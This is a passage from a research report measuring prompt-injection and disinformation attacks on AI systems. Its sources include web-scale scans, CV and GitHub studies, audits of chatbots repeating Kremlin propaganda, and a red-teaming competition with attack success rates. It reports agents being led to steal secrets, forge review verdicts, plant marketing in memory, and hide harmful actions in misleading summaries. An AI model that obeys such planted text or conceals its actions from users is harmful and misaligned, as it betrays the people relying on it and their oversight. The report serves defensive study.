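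Phone numbers are an exception to the argument that software has no independent way to check what is true, because each company knows its own number. Blumenthal and another search specialist, Lily Ray, told The Washington Post that Google already holds vetted business information, and they argue that it should take phone numbers only from that source. Google replied that its results were effective for common customer-service searches and that it was working on rarer ones.

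Chatbots also recommend fake shops, though it is less clear in these cases that anyone is attacking the AI system. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, including some that impersonated real retailers or sold knock-offs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. Shoppers could lose money by believing these recommendations, but some of the sites may have been built to deceive shoppers directly, and the chatbots may simply have chosen their sources badly.

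### Package names that models invent

Programmers often ask a model which software package to use, and it sometimes recommends one that does not exist. Trying to install it normally produces an error, but an attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it, so that the installation works. This is called *slopsquatting*, after typosquatting, in which attackers register common misspellings of real names.

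In 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models were recommending a package called "huggingface-cli", which did not exist. The name was plausible because a real command has the same name, but programmers install that command through a package with a different name. As a test, Lanyado registered the name and uploaded an empty package, which received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The installation instructions for one of Alibaba's research projects also used the wrong name.

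The downloads suggest that many people believed the name was real, but they do not show how many. Some may have come from automated systems, as in the Cline case, and a programmer could have guessed this name without asking a model. Nobody was harmed, because the package was empty. As of July 2026, no criminal attack using slopsquatting had been reported.

Attackers nevertheless have a large opportunity. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) found that 19.7% of the packages recommended by the models it tested did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, and the models invented more than 205,000 different names. Those models are now old, so the percentages are not a guide to current ones.

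Slopsquatting fits the definition of a belief attack only loosely. The attacker does not influence the model, but registers a malicious package under a name the model has invented. A programmer then installs the package, falsely believing it is legitimate. If a coding agent invents the name and installs the package without anyone reviewing the choice, no person has been misled, and the outcome is an unwanted action instead.

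### Research papers and job applications

Some attackers try to influence a judgement that someone else will rely on. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, contained hidden instructions asking AI tools for a favourable review. The instructions were in white or tiny text, which a human reviewer would miss but a model would read. A reviewer who relied on a chatbot's assessment of such a paper would be misled, and so would the editor or conference that used the review.

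Unlike researchers testing a product, these authors stood to gain if the instructions worked. But the papers do not reach even the first level of proof, because a planted instruction does not show that any model followed it. The hidden text alone also does not show that a reviewer ever gave one of the papers to a chatbot, because they were preprints, which authors post online themselves.

One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI, but the wording of the instructions counts against this. An author who wanted to catch such reviewers could have told the model to insert an unusual phrase and then looked for it in the review. An instruction to write only praise adds no such phrase, and it benefits the author whenever it works.

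There is less evidence of attacks through CVs. David C's example of an applicant who hides an instruction to approve them is hypothetical, as is a similar one in Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack*. The attack is technically plausible because a hiring tool has to read text that applicants write. It is a belief attack on the operator if a recruiter sees a high score and comes to think well of the applicant, and an execution attack if the software sends interview invitations based on the score alone.

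A false assessment is also harder to prove than a false phone number, because there is no correct score to compare it with. An employer who found hidden text in a CV could run the CV through the same model with and without that text. Scores can vary between runs on identical text, so the employer would need to repeat the comparison several times before concluding that the hidden text had changed the score.

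## Observation at scale: planted instructions on the web and false claims in AI answers

Case reports can prove that an attack works, but researchers have to search a large amount of material to learn how often people try it. Some have scanned web pages, CVs and code repositories for text aimed at AI systems. Others have asked popular chatbots sets of questions and counted the false answers. None of these studies traces a planted text to a person who believed the AI's output.

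### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. The main difficulty was that most pages containing typical prompt injection wording were research papers, security blogs and other writing about the subject. Google therefore used software to pick out pages with known phrases, then had Gemini judge whether the suspicious text fit the page's subject or looked out of place, and people reviewed what was left.

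Most of what Google found was harmless or commercial. Some site owners had hidden joke instructions to change an assistant's tone, and others wanted to add context to AI summaries, promote their business or keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and found little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

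News reports, including Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, highlighted Google's finding that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the underlying counts, so this could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google counted theft and destruction as malicious, but not promotion. The 32% therefore describes attempts at disclosure and execution, and attempts to influence belief could have grown faster or not at all.

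In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report the kind of counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases, then grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were genuine prompt injections. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses searched.

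The researchers then added 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, bringing the total to 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites). The additions show more of what people plant, but not how common planting is, because the researchers found them by searching for the phrases directly.

Only 54 templates account for 95% of the instances. One of them, which tells a model to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half the total. Its spread may be due more to one popular piece of software or advice than to a thousand separate decisions. Help Net Security reports that the security company Forcepoint also saw templates repeated across several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

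Site operators planted about 80% of the Common Crawl instances, often in technical headers that browsers don't display. Visitors planted 1.8%, for example in comments. Many of the operators wanted to stop AI companies from copying personal details or copyrighted text. Doing that on their own websites doesn't compromise anyone's assistant, so not all of the 15,387 instances are attacks.

To test whether the instructions had any effect, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Each model received each page in four formats, and the models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows a sentence was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

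Models rarely followed planted instructions when they received the whole unprocessed page. However, about a quarter of those runs produced no usable answer, mostly because the page was too long, so the low rate partly reflects failed runs rather than resistance. The rates also apply only to instructions found on the web, many of them crude, and a skilled attacker could write more effective ones.

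### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft studied link to an AI assistant. The link's web address contains an ordinary request for a summary, followed by the instruction to remember the company. Clicking the button enters both as the user's own message, so the assistant has little reason to treat either as someone else's instruction.

Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Some prompts planted whole paragraphs of marketing copy. All the companies were real businesses, and many may have seen this as ordinary marketing. A free software package, CiteMET, generates the buttons, and its promoters describe it as a way to "build presence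 in AI memory".

Microsoft calls the practice *AI recommendation poisoning*. It counts as a belief attack if a later recommendation sways the user, because the user agreed to a summary, not to a lasting preference. The motive is similar to that of search engine optimisation, but a planted memory changes one person's assistant, and that person may not know the memory exists, whereas everyone can see a search ranking.

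The study counts prompts but doesn't report how many users clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviours that others had reported earlier. It looked specifically for promotional prompts aimed at memory, so the study can't show how common these are compared with attempts to steal data.

### Hidden text in CVs

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, studied 196,682 anonymised CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ, material that web scans can't reach. Their detector looked for text that a person would not see, such as white or tiny lettering, then used a language model to judge whether the applicant had hidden it on purpose. It flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%.

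More than 90% of these contained hidden skills or job experience, with no instruction to the model. Applicants were doing this in 2019, before employers commonly used language models, to get past software that searched for keywords. The proportions in the two sets of CVs suggest that only about 140 applicants, or 0.07%, hid an instruction, which is the better figure for prompt injection as defined here. The others who hid text planted false or padded data, which can still mislead a recruiter.

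Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, which seems too confident. When they checked a sample of 62,029 CVs with a second detector and by hand, they estimated that about 110 of the first detector's 793 hits were false alarms, while the second detector added only 41 genuine cases. They found no cases in 100 CVs that both detectors had cleared, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%, or some 1,800 CVs. The true share could be somewhat below 1% or well above it.

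The trend is also less alarming than for the web. In the longer-running set of CVs, the share with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, reached about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect it fell because applicants have become more afraid of getting caught.

### Attacks on coding agents

A planted instruction can do more damage on GitHub, because projects let AI agents read bug reports and often give those agents passwords or a shell. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, November 2026) reports a search of 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments. Nakibly and Babo first tried matching phrases, as the web studies had done, on one month of material. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms.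 Many of the false alarms came from people discussing prompt injection or testing their own defences.

They then searched for hidden text of any wording. GitHub does not display HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code, but an agent usually receives them along with everything else. The researchers narrowed the results in stages:

1. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text.
2. Two language models, one after the other, reduced these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI system.
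3. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from a form that GitHub had filled in automatically from the project's own template, so the person who posted the item had not written it.
4. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281.

Only 43 of the 2,281 were attacks, or one for every 3.3 million items searched. Two-thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, such as a marker claiming a task so that another agent would not start it. Before the manual review, the second model had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but only 32 of those were. Relying on the model's labels would have overstated the number of attacks by a factor of more than 20.

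Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal secrets from the agent. Another 16 tried to use it for an unrelated task, although 11 of these came from one account that wanted agents to follow it and promote its projects. The other eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by telling it that a bug report had already passed review. These attackers were more careful than most people who plant text on web pages. Nine of the attacks named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's configuration.

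Some of the attackers may have been researchers hoping for a bug bounty, since six of the attacks sent data to services popular with security testers. However, a criminal could use these services just as easily.

When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models with simulated tools, four never complied. The fifth, a small, fast model, carried out eight of the 43 attacks in whole or in part. Projects tend to choose small models for agents that run on every new bug report, so the fifth model's result may be the most relevant. However, the test allowed each model only one response and did not include the projects' own defences.

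The count of 43 excludes attacks written in visible text. The attack on Cline probably came through the visible title of a bug report, so this search would not have counted it. The count also excludes 30 attempts to make ordinary software run commands placed in a bug report, which resemble the one that started the Nx attack.

### Do attempts to shape belief outnumber theft and destruction?

The most common aim of these attacks depends on where researchers look. On the open web, it is to influence belief. Khodayari and colleagues labelled 1,521 instructions as reputation manipulation, such as demands for a positive review, compared with 13 that tried to extract information and 157 that contained destructive commands. Reputation manipulation therefore outnumbers the other two categories combined by about nine to one. A single site contributed 541 of the reputation manipulation instructions,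 but the ratio is still almost six to one without it. Reputation manipulation appeared on 139 hosts, compared with at most 34 for the other two categories.

| Study | Disclosure | Execution | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, web pages | A small number | Some deletion commands | Promotion of businesses, not counted |
| Khodayari and colleagues, web pages | 13 | 157 | 1,521 |
| Microsoft, links in email | Not sought | Not sought | About 50 prompts |
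| Zhang and colleagues, CVs | None reported | None reported | 2,030 flagged, if a recruiter relies on the result |
| Nakibly and Babo, GitHub | 19 | 16 | Up to 8 |

The forged verdicts on GitHub, like inflated CV scores, can lead to a false belief if a person relies on them or an unwanted action if software does. Even if all eight forged verdicts count as belief attacks, theft and unwanted actions on GitHub outnumber them by more than four to one.

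The difference most likely comes from what each AI system can do. A search assistant mostly answers questions, so an attacker gains most from a favourable answer, while a coding agent may hold a password worth stealing. The web data follow the same pattern, with promotional text aimed mostly at search assistants and the rare attempts at theft aimed mostly at customer-support agents, which may have access to private records. If people give their browsing assistants more access, attempts at theft could make up a larger share of the planted instructions on the open web.

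The largest group of planted instructions on the web, some 8,469 of them, tells a model to produce rubbish, such as strings of random numbers. These instructions fit none of the three outcomes. They are closer to attacks on availability, because a person who asks for a summary and gets random numbers is unlikely to believe anything new.

### The Pravda network

A search for planted instructions would miss an article that tells a lie but contains no instruction. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-known suspected example of publishing lies for chatbots to repeat. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder found that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a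 day.

The network publishes a huge number of articles but has few readers, so in February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that it seemed to be aimed at chatbots. Researchers call this *LLM grooming*. It could work in two ways. Developers might collect the articles as training data, which would affect the model itself. Or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web to answer a question, which would affect only the answers for which the search returns those articles.

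*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reported a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Ten leading chatbots repeated the Moscow network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 false stories, and about 48% of the answers debunked the claim. Sadeghi and Blachez also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told an audience of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

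NewsGuard also runs regular audits of false claims in the news, from any source. In an audit later in 2025, reported by Mezha, the error rate ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. Sadeghi attributed the overall rise in errors to chatbots searching the web when they would previously often have refused to answer. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found an error rate of more than 28% across 11 chatbots in January. These audits used different claims from the Pravda test, so they do not show whether the network's influence grew or shrank.

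### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, in four separate sessions per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

They explain the citations by *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If someone asks about an obscure event that only the Pravda network has covered, a chatbot that searches the web will find the Pravda article, whether or not anyone planted it for that purpose. Their questions came in three types, and each question produced 32 answers, so the rate for each type can be worked out:

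| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that major outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 | 0% |
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 | 8.75% |
| Matched to very specific Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |

An audit's overall result is an average of such rates, weighted by how many questions of each type the auditor asks:

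overall rate = (share of type 1 × rate for type 1) + (share of type 2 × rate for type 2) + …

With these chatbots on this day, an auditor who asked only about widely debunked claims would have reported 0%, and one who asked only about details from Pravda stories would have reported 12.5%. Results can differ even between questions of the same type. The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, shows that NewsGuard's question about whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, a social network, produced no Pravda citations. The choice of chatbot also mattered, since nearly all the citations came from Copilot.

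The Harvard Kennedy School journal that published the study classes it as a research note, and it has considerable limits. Asking each question 32 times shows how consistent the chatbots are, but the study covers only 13 questions. Alyukov and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. The last criticism is hard to assess because NewsGuard did report answers that debunked a claim separately, and outsiders can't check how it distinguished them from answers that repeated it.

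Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. This is evidence against the network being the main source of the errors, at least through web search. The study can't rule out influence through training data, because that would not leave a link.

The evidence for data voids is good, but it does not rule out grooming. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas this one translates everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without choosing them. Chatbots were found to cite Pravda only on obscure questions, which is what one would expect whether the network had successfully tried to influence web searches or had not tried at all. The finding is better evidence against grooming through training data, which ought to affect answers on well-known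 topics too.

Lawfare describes how the two explanations can combine: propagandists repeat a story across fringe sites until it dominates the results for its particular terms, and chatbots then pick it up. The data void leaves the chatbot with no better source than the propagandists' false story. The user gets a false answer whether or not someone planted it, but intent matters to an investigator, because without it the false answer is an accident and not a belief attack.

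### The dispute in late 2026

Several larger studies in 2026 produced results that seem to contradict one another, mostly because they asked different questions and counted different things.

| Study | Questions about | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demos, July | Claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation | Answers that supported or amplified the claim | About one in six |
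| GDI, October | Topics with little mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated contested or false claims | 70% for Claude Sonnet 5, 71% for Mistral Large |
| NATO StratCom, November | The 2026 Latvian election | Answers that cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the Wagner group's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had set up. About a sixth of the answers supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. Counting the 31% as failures would raise the failure rate from about a sixth to nearly half.

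GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) has the highest rates because its researchers chose subjects on which they had already shown that a data void existed. This is a sensible way to find a weakness, but it gives little information about ordinary use. GDI, which tracks disinformation, based the percentages on 128 answers from each model.

In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 AI answers for NATO's centre for strategic communications. An assistant was more than eight times as likely to cite a hostile-state source when asked in Russian as when asked in Latvian, so the language of a question can matter as much as its subject. These citations did not become more common as the election approached, and the researchers mainly attribute them to how assistants retrieve sources. An assistant may cite a state outlet for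 an ordinary fact or to contradict the outlet, so a citation does not mean that the answer repeated a falsehood.

The same caution applies to a Reporters Without Borders investigation. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports the group's finding that most chatbots give users access to content from outlets under EU sanctions. This access may well be a legal problem, but a chatbot can show someone an RT article without endorsing it.

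Other results were more favourable to the chatbots. In August, NPR tested them with 30 questions, developed with NewsGuard researchers and based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and judged that the chatbots had done "surprisingly well" (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). In December, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) summarised their new study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The study found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier audits suggested, especially when answering general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

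Greene and Shapiro say that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it used too few questions. That can't be the whole explanation, since a small random sample is about as likely to understate the problem as to overstate it. The bigger problem was probably that auditors started from known propaganda and looked for places where chatbots might fail, instead of choosing questions at random. A larger set of questions helps if it also includes ordinary ones.

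The later studies suggest that a leading chatbot is unlikely to repeat Kremlin propaganda when someone asks a general question in English about the war in Ukraine. The risk is much higher when someone asks in Russian or asks about an obscure claim, as people who have just seen a rumour online are likely to do.

### What field studies miss

Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, which excludes most social media. Private email is also missing, apart from the links that Microsoft examined. An attacker who wants to mislead Maria about a supplier's bank account would send her an email, and no scan of the public web would find it. Such scans would also miss the Gemini calendar invitations and attacks that follow EchoLeak's pattern. These private channels suit targeted attacks, so scans of the public web may overstate the share of pranks and promotion.

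Some public attacks also escape detection. A website can show a planted instruction only to visitors it identifies as AI agents, and give Common Crawl a clean page. Searches for English phrases miss other languages and unusual wording, and text searches miss instructions inside images. More sensitive detectors would not easily fix this, because attacks are so rare that false alarms can far outnumber real cases. Zhang and colleagues tried a general-purpose detector on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text. It caught 87 of them, but fewer than 1% of the CVs it flagged contained hidden text, so it must have flagged more than 8,700 in total.

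The number of planted texts is also a poor measure of how many people they reach. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, two websites account for 1,463 of the pages, all containing a request to tell a story. Public counts also miss instructions sent privately, such as in a single email to a finance director. The same study found lower rates of planted text on the 10,000 most popular sites, so an average user's assistant probably encounters it less often than the share of pages suggests. To estimate the number of victims, researchers would need to know which assistants read each page, whether they followed the planted text and what happened next.

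Audits of chatbots have a similar gap, because researchers write the questions and already know which answers are false. AI companies have records of what users ask, and Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish summaries. Auditors could then weight each type of question by how often people ask it, but they still would not know how many users believed the answers.

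## Experiments on models: how often attacks succeed

In an experiment, unlike in most case reports, researchers record every attempt, so they can calculate an *attack success rate*, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The rate depends heavily on who attacks and on what the researchers count as an attempt or a success.

### A competition that required concealment

Most experiments check only whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that also checked what the agent told its user. The security company Gray Swan ran it for three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes and help from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models. To win, they generally had to make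 an agent carry out a harmful action and then give an answer that showed no sign of it.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, banking or running a home in 18 of them, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard in 8. Each scenario began with an ordinary request and a conversation already under way, and left one gap for the attacker's text, such as the body of an email or a comment in some code. The harmful action was always close to the agent's real task. For example, the attacker might steer an agent asked to fix a bug into adding a hidden way into the software.

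In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a message about a critical contract deadline and a fake marketing email that carries the attacker's text. If the attack succeeds, the assistant marks the deadline message as read and leaves it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user may miss the deadline.

This is an execution attack and an attempted belief attack, and each makes the other more harmful. Marking a message as read does little damage if the summary still mentions the deadline, and if the summary leaves the deadline out but the message still appears as unread, the user may notice it later.

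In 32 scenarios, a program and a language model both judged whether an attack had worked. The program compared the agent's actions with the target action. The language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and every score had to be above 7. One criterion was always concealment, and some scenarios also tested whether the answer misled the user about what the agent had done. Seven other scenarios used only the program, so an attack could count as a success there without passing the concealment test, and two used only the language model.

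The competition showed that agents can produce misleading answers, which is only the first level of proof for belief attacks, because no real user read the answers. In many scenarios, the false impression would also be narrower than in the email example, where the user is wrong about their own obligations. A programmer who receives a clean report about a bug fix, for instance, is wrong about what the agent did.

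### What the competition found

Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. The success rate by model ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the model rankings, and against Opus in 13.

The success rate depends on whether abandoned attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which seems right because an abandoned attempt is usually a failure, though a few may have been successes that the participant did not recognise. Dividing by only the 67,634 submitted attempts would give a success rate of 12.8%.

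For scenarios with both judges, the success rate is a product of two chances:

P(success) = P(harmful action) × P(answer passes | harmful action)

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed in about 53% of those cases, which gives the overall rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's answer passed in 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action. Dividing its overall rate of 0.5% by 23.7% suggests that it took the action in about 2% of attempts, four times the overall rate. In most of those cases, the answer revealed something the attack was meant to hide or failed another criterion.

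The higher figure is the better measure for harms that a later warning can't undo, such as an agent sending a salary review to a stranger. The lower figure suits harms that the user could stop or reverse if warned in time, such as a missed deadline. The share of answers that passed may be somewhat inflated, since participants saw each answer before deciding whether to submit it and had little reason to submit one that exposed the attack.

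Resisting a harmful action and admitting to having taken one seem to be partly separate abilities. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to attack than the older Nova 1 Premier, but once it had taken the harmful action, its answer more often failed to admit it (37.8% against 33.2%). Training a model to ignore planted instructions may not make it more open about the ones it follows.

General ability was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Across the 13 models, those that scored higher on a test of graduate-level science had slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Success rates also varied by task, from 4.8% of attempts on tool-using agents to 3.1% on agents operating a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the rate was lowest for coding because those scenarios, which they built from real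 transcripts, looked more like the material developers use in safety training.

### Why the result is an upper bound

An outsider who emails Maria has to guess what else is in her inbox and what her assistant can do. Participants in the competition knew the exact action they had to cause, and they saw the whole conversation and the tools the agent had already used before they wrote their text. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off filters that normally screen the text. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of real-world success rates. Many planted instructions in the real world are cruder. Khodayari and colleagues collected such instructions from web pages, and models followed them in only 1.6% of runs.

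The term "upper bound" is fair for what attackers know but not for their skill, because the 3.2% averages the work of experts with the failed experiments of beginners. A small number of participants disproportionately influenced the results. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, accounts for 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. A person who started with that template would probably do much better than average.

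Two other choices may have made the models look easier to attack than they would be in use. Most models ran without *thinking*, a mode in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the researchers reran a set of successful attacks on the Chinese model Kimi K2, 30% worked with thinking and 35% without it. They also ran each attack only once during the competition, so some successes were partly luck.

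### What happens over repeated attempts

A success rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p = 0.005, the chance of at least one success in n = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. That chance first exceeds 50% at the 139th attempt.

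Real attempts do not behave this way, mainly because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose that 99 of 100 scenarios are impossible to break and attacks on the other succeed half the time. The average rate is 0.5%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will have broken only one, not the 39 that the formula gives for that rate. The share of scenarios broken after n attempts on each is the average of 1 − (1 − pₛ)ⁿ, where pₛ is the success rate for each scenario. Unless the scenarios are all equally difficult, that average is lower than the formula gives for the average rate.

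The table below gives three sets of results that allow a check. The number of attempts in the first row is an average, because participants chose which scenarios to attack. The second row comes from VentureBeat's report on a Claude model that Anthropic released in February 2026. The third comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September.

| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken if attempts were independent and equally difficult | Scenarios actually broken |
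|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition | 0.5% | About 324 | About 30 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | All | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | All 40 | 31 of 40 |

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts instead of 200. In the coding test, nine scenarios withstood 200 attempts each, which would be almost impossible if every attempt had a 9.26% chance of success. Readers can therefore learn little about the risk from a persistent attacker from a per-attempt rate alone. They also need the share of scenarios broken and the number of attempts allowed.

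An attacker who finds a text that works can use it again, which can raise the success rate. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, some failed the second time, but at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families. For an attacker who already has a working text, that rate is more relevant than 0.5%.

The best attacks also worked on other models. The researchers reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on every other model, and the success rate ranged from 44% to 81% depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. A criminal who does not know which assistant a victim uses would therefore probably have more success with text developed against the strongest model available.

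Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. The attempts all use the same words, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. Depending on how good the text is, the email may affect nobody or hundreds of people. The average number of victims might be the same as for a thousand unrelated attacks, but the chance of a very large incident is higher. The competition can't show how large such an incident could be, because participants wrote each text for one particular conversation and Maria's inbox differs from everyone else's.

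### From fixed benchmarks to new rounds

Researchers compare models using a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. AgentDojo, from 2024, shows planted text to agents that call tools. WASP, from 2025, does much the same with agents that use websites. Both count an attack as successful when the agent pursues the attacker's goal, which may be an unwanted action (execution) or the release of private data (disclosure). Neither requires the agent to hide what it did, nor do the six other earlier benchmarks that Dziemian and colleagues compared with their own.

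Benchmarks of this kind quickly become outdated because their attacks stay the same while developers train new models to resist them. A low attack success rate may then mean that a model has become safer or only that the attacks are old. Attacks designed against a particular defence often succeed when a fixed set of attacks fails.

Gray Swan has responded by running new competitions and updating its benchmark. The version that Anthropic reports combines rounds from the first two quarters of 2026. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate with 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

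That gap is wide, and Gray Swan ran the tests, not Anthropic. But the conditions differed. Gray Swan tested Anthropic's models with the company's usual filters for dangerous requests but without its protections against prompt injection, and tested other companies' models as the public receives them. Anthropic also leaves out models that participants had attacked in recent rounds, because the attacks would fit those models too well. This is a reasonable way to keep the comparison fair, but it means the attackers had not practised on Fable 5.1. Its 0.1% is therefore not comparable with the 0.5% for Opus 4.5, which people were attacking directly.

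### The same model against different attackers

For other tests in the same card, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that improves with practice. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios used in testing and allowed it 200 attempts at each. In the browser test, Anthropic used attacks that professional testers had developed against an older model. The table gives success rates per attempt for three Claude models, with thinking on and without Anthropic's detectors for planted instructions.

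| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Operating a screen, Shade | 0.07% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Browser, attacks written for an older model | 2.64% | 2.09% | 0.28% |

The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios. Changing only the attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%. In February, VentureBeat had reported a rate of 0% over 200 attempts for Opus 4.6 in a coding test. Such results depend as much on the attacker as on the model, so a rate near zero may not last once someone builds a better attacker.

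The order of the models also changes from row to row. Sonnet 5 did best in coding and browsing but worst at operating a screen, so no single ranking of the three models fits every row.

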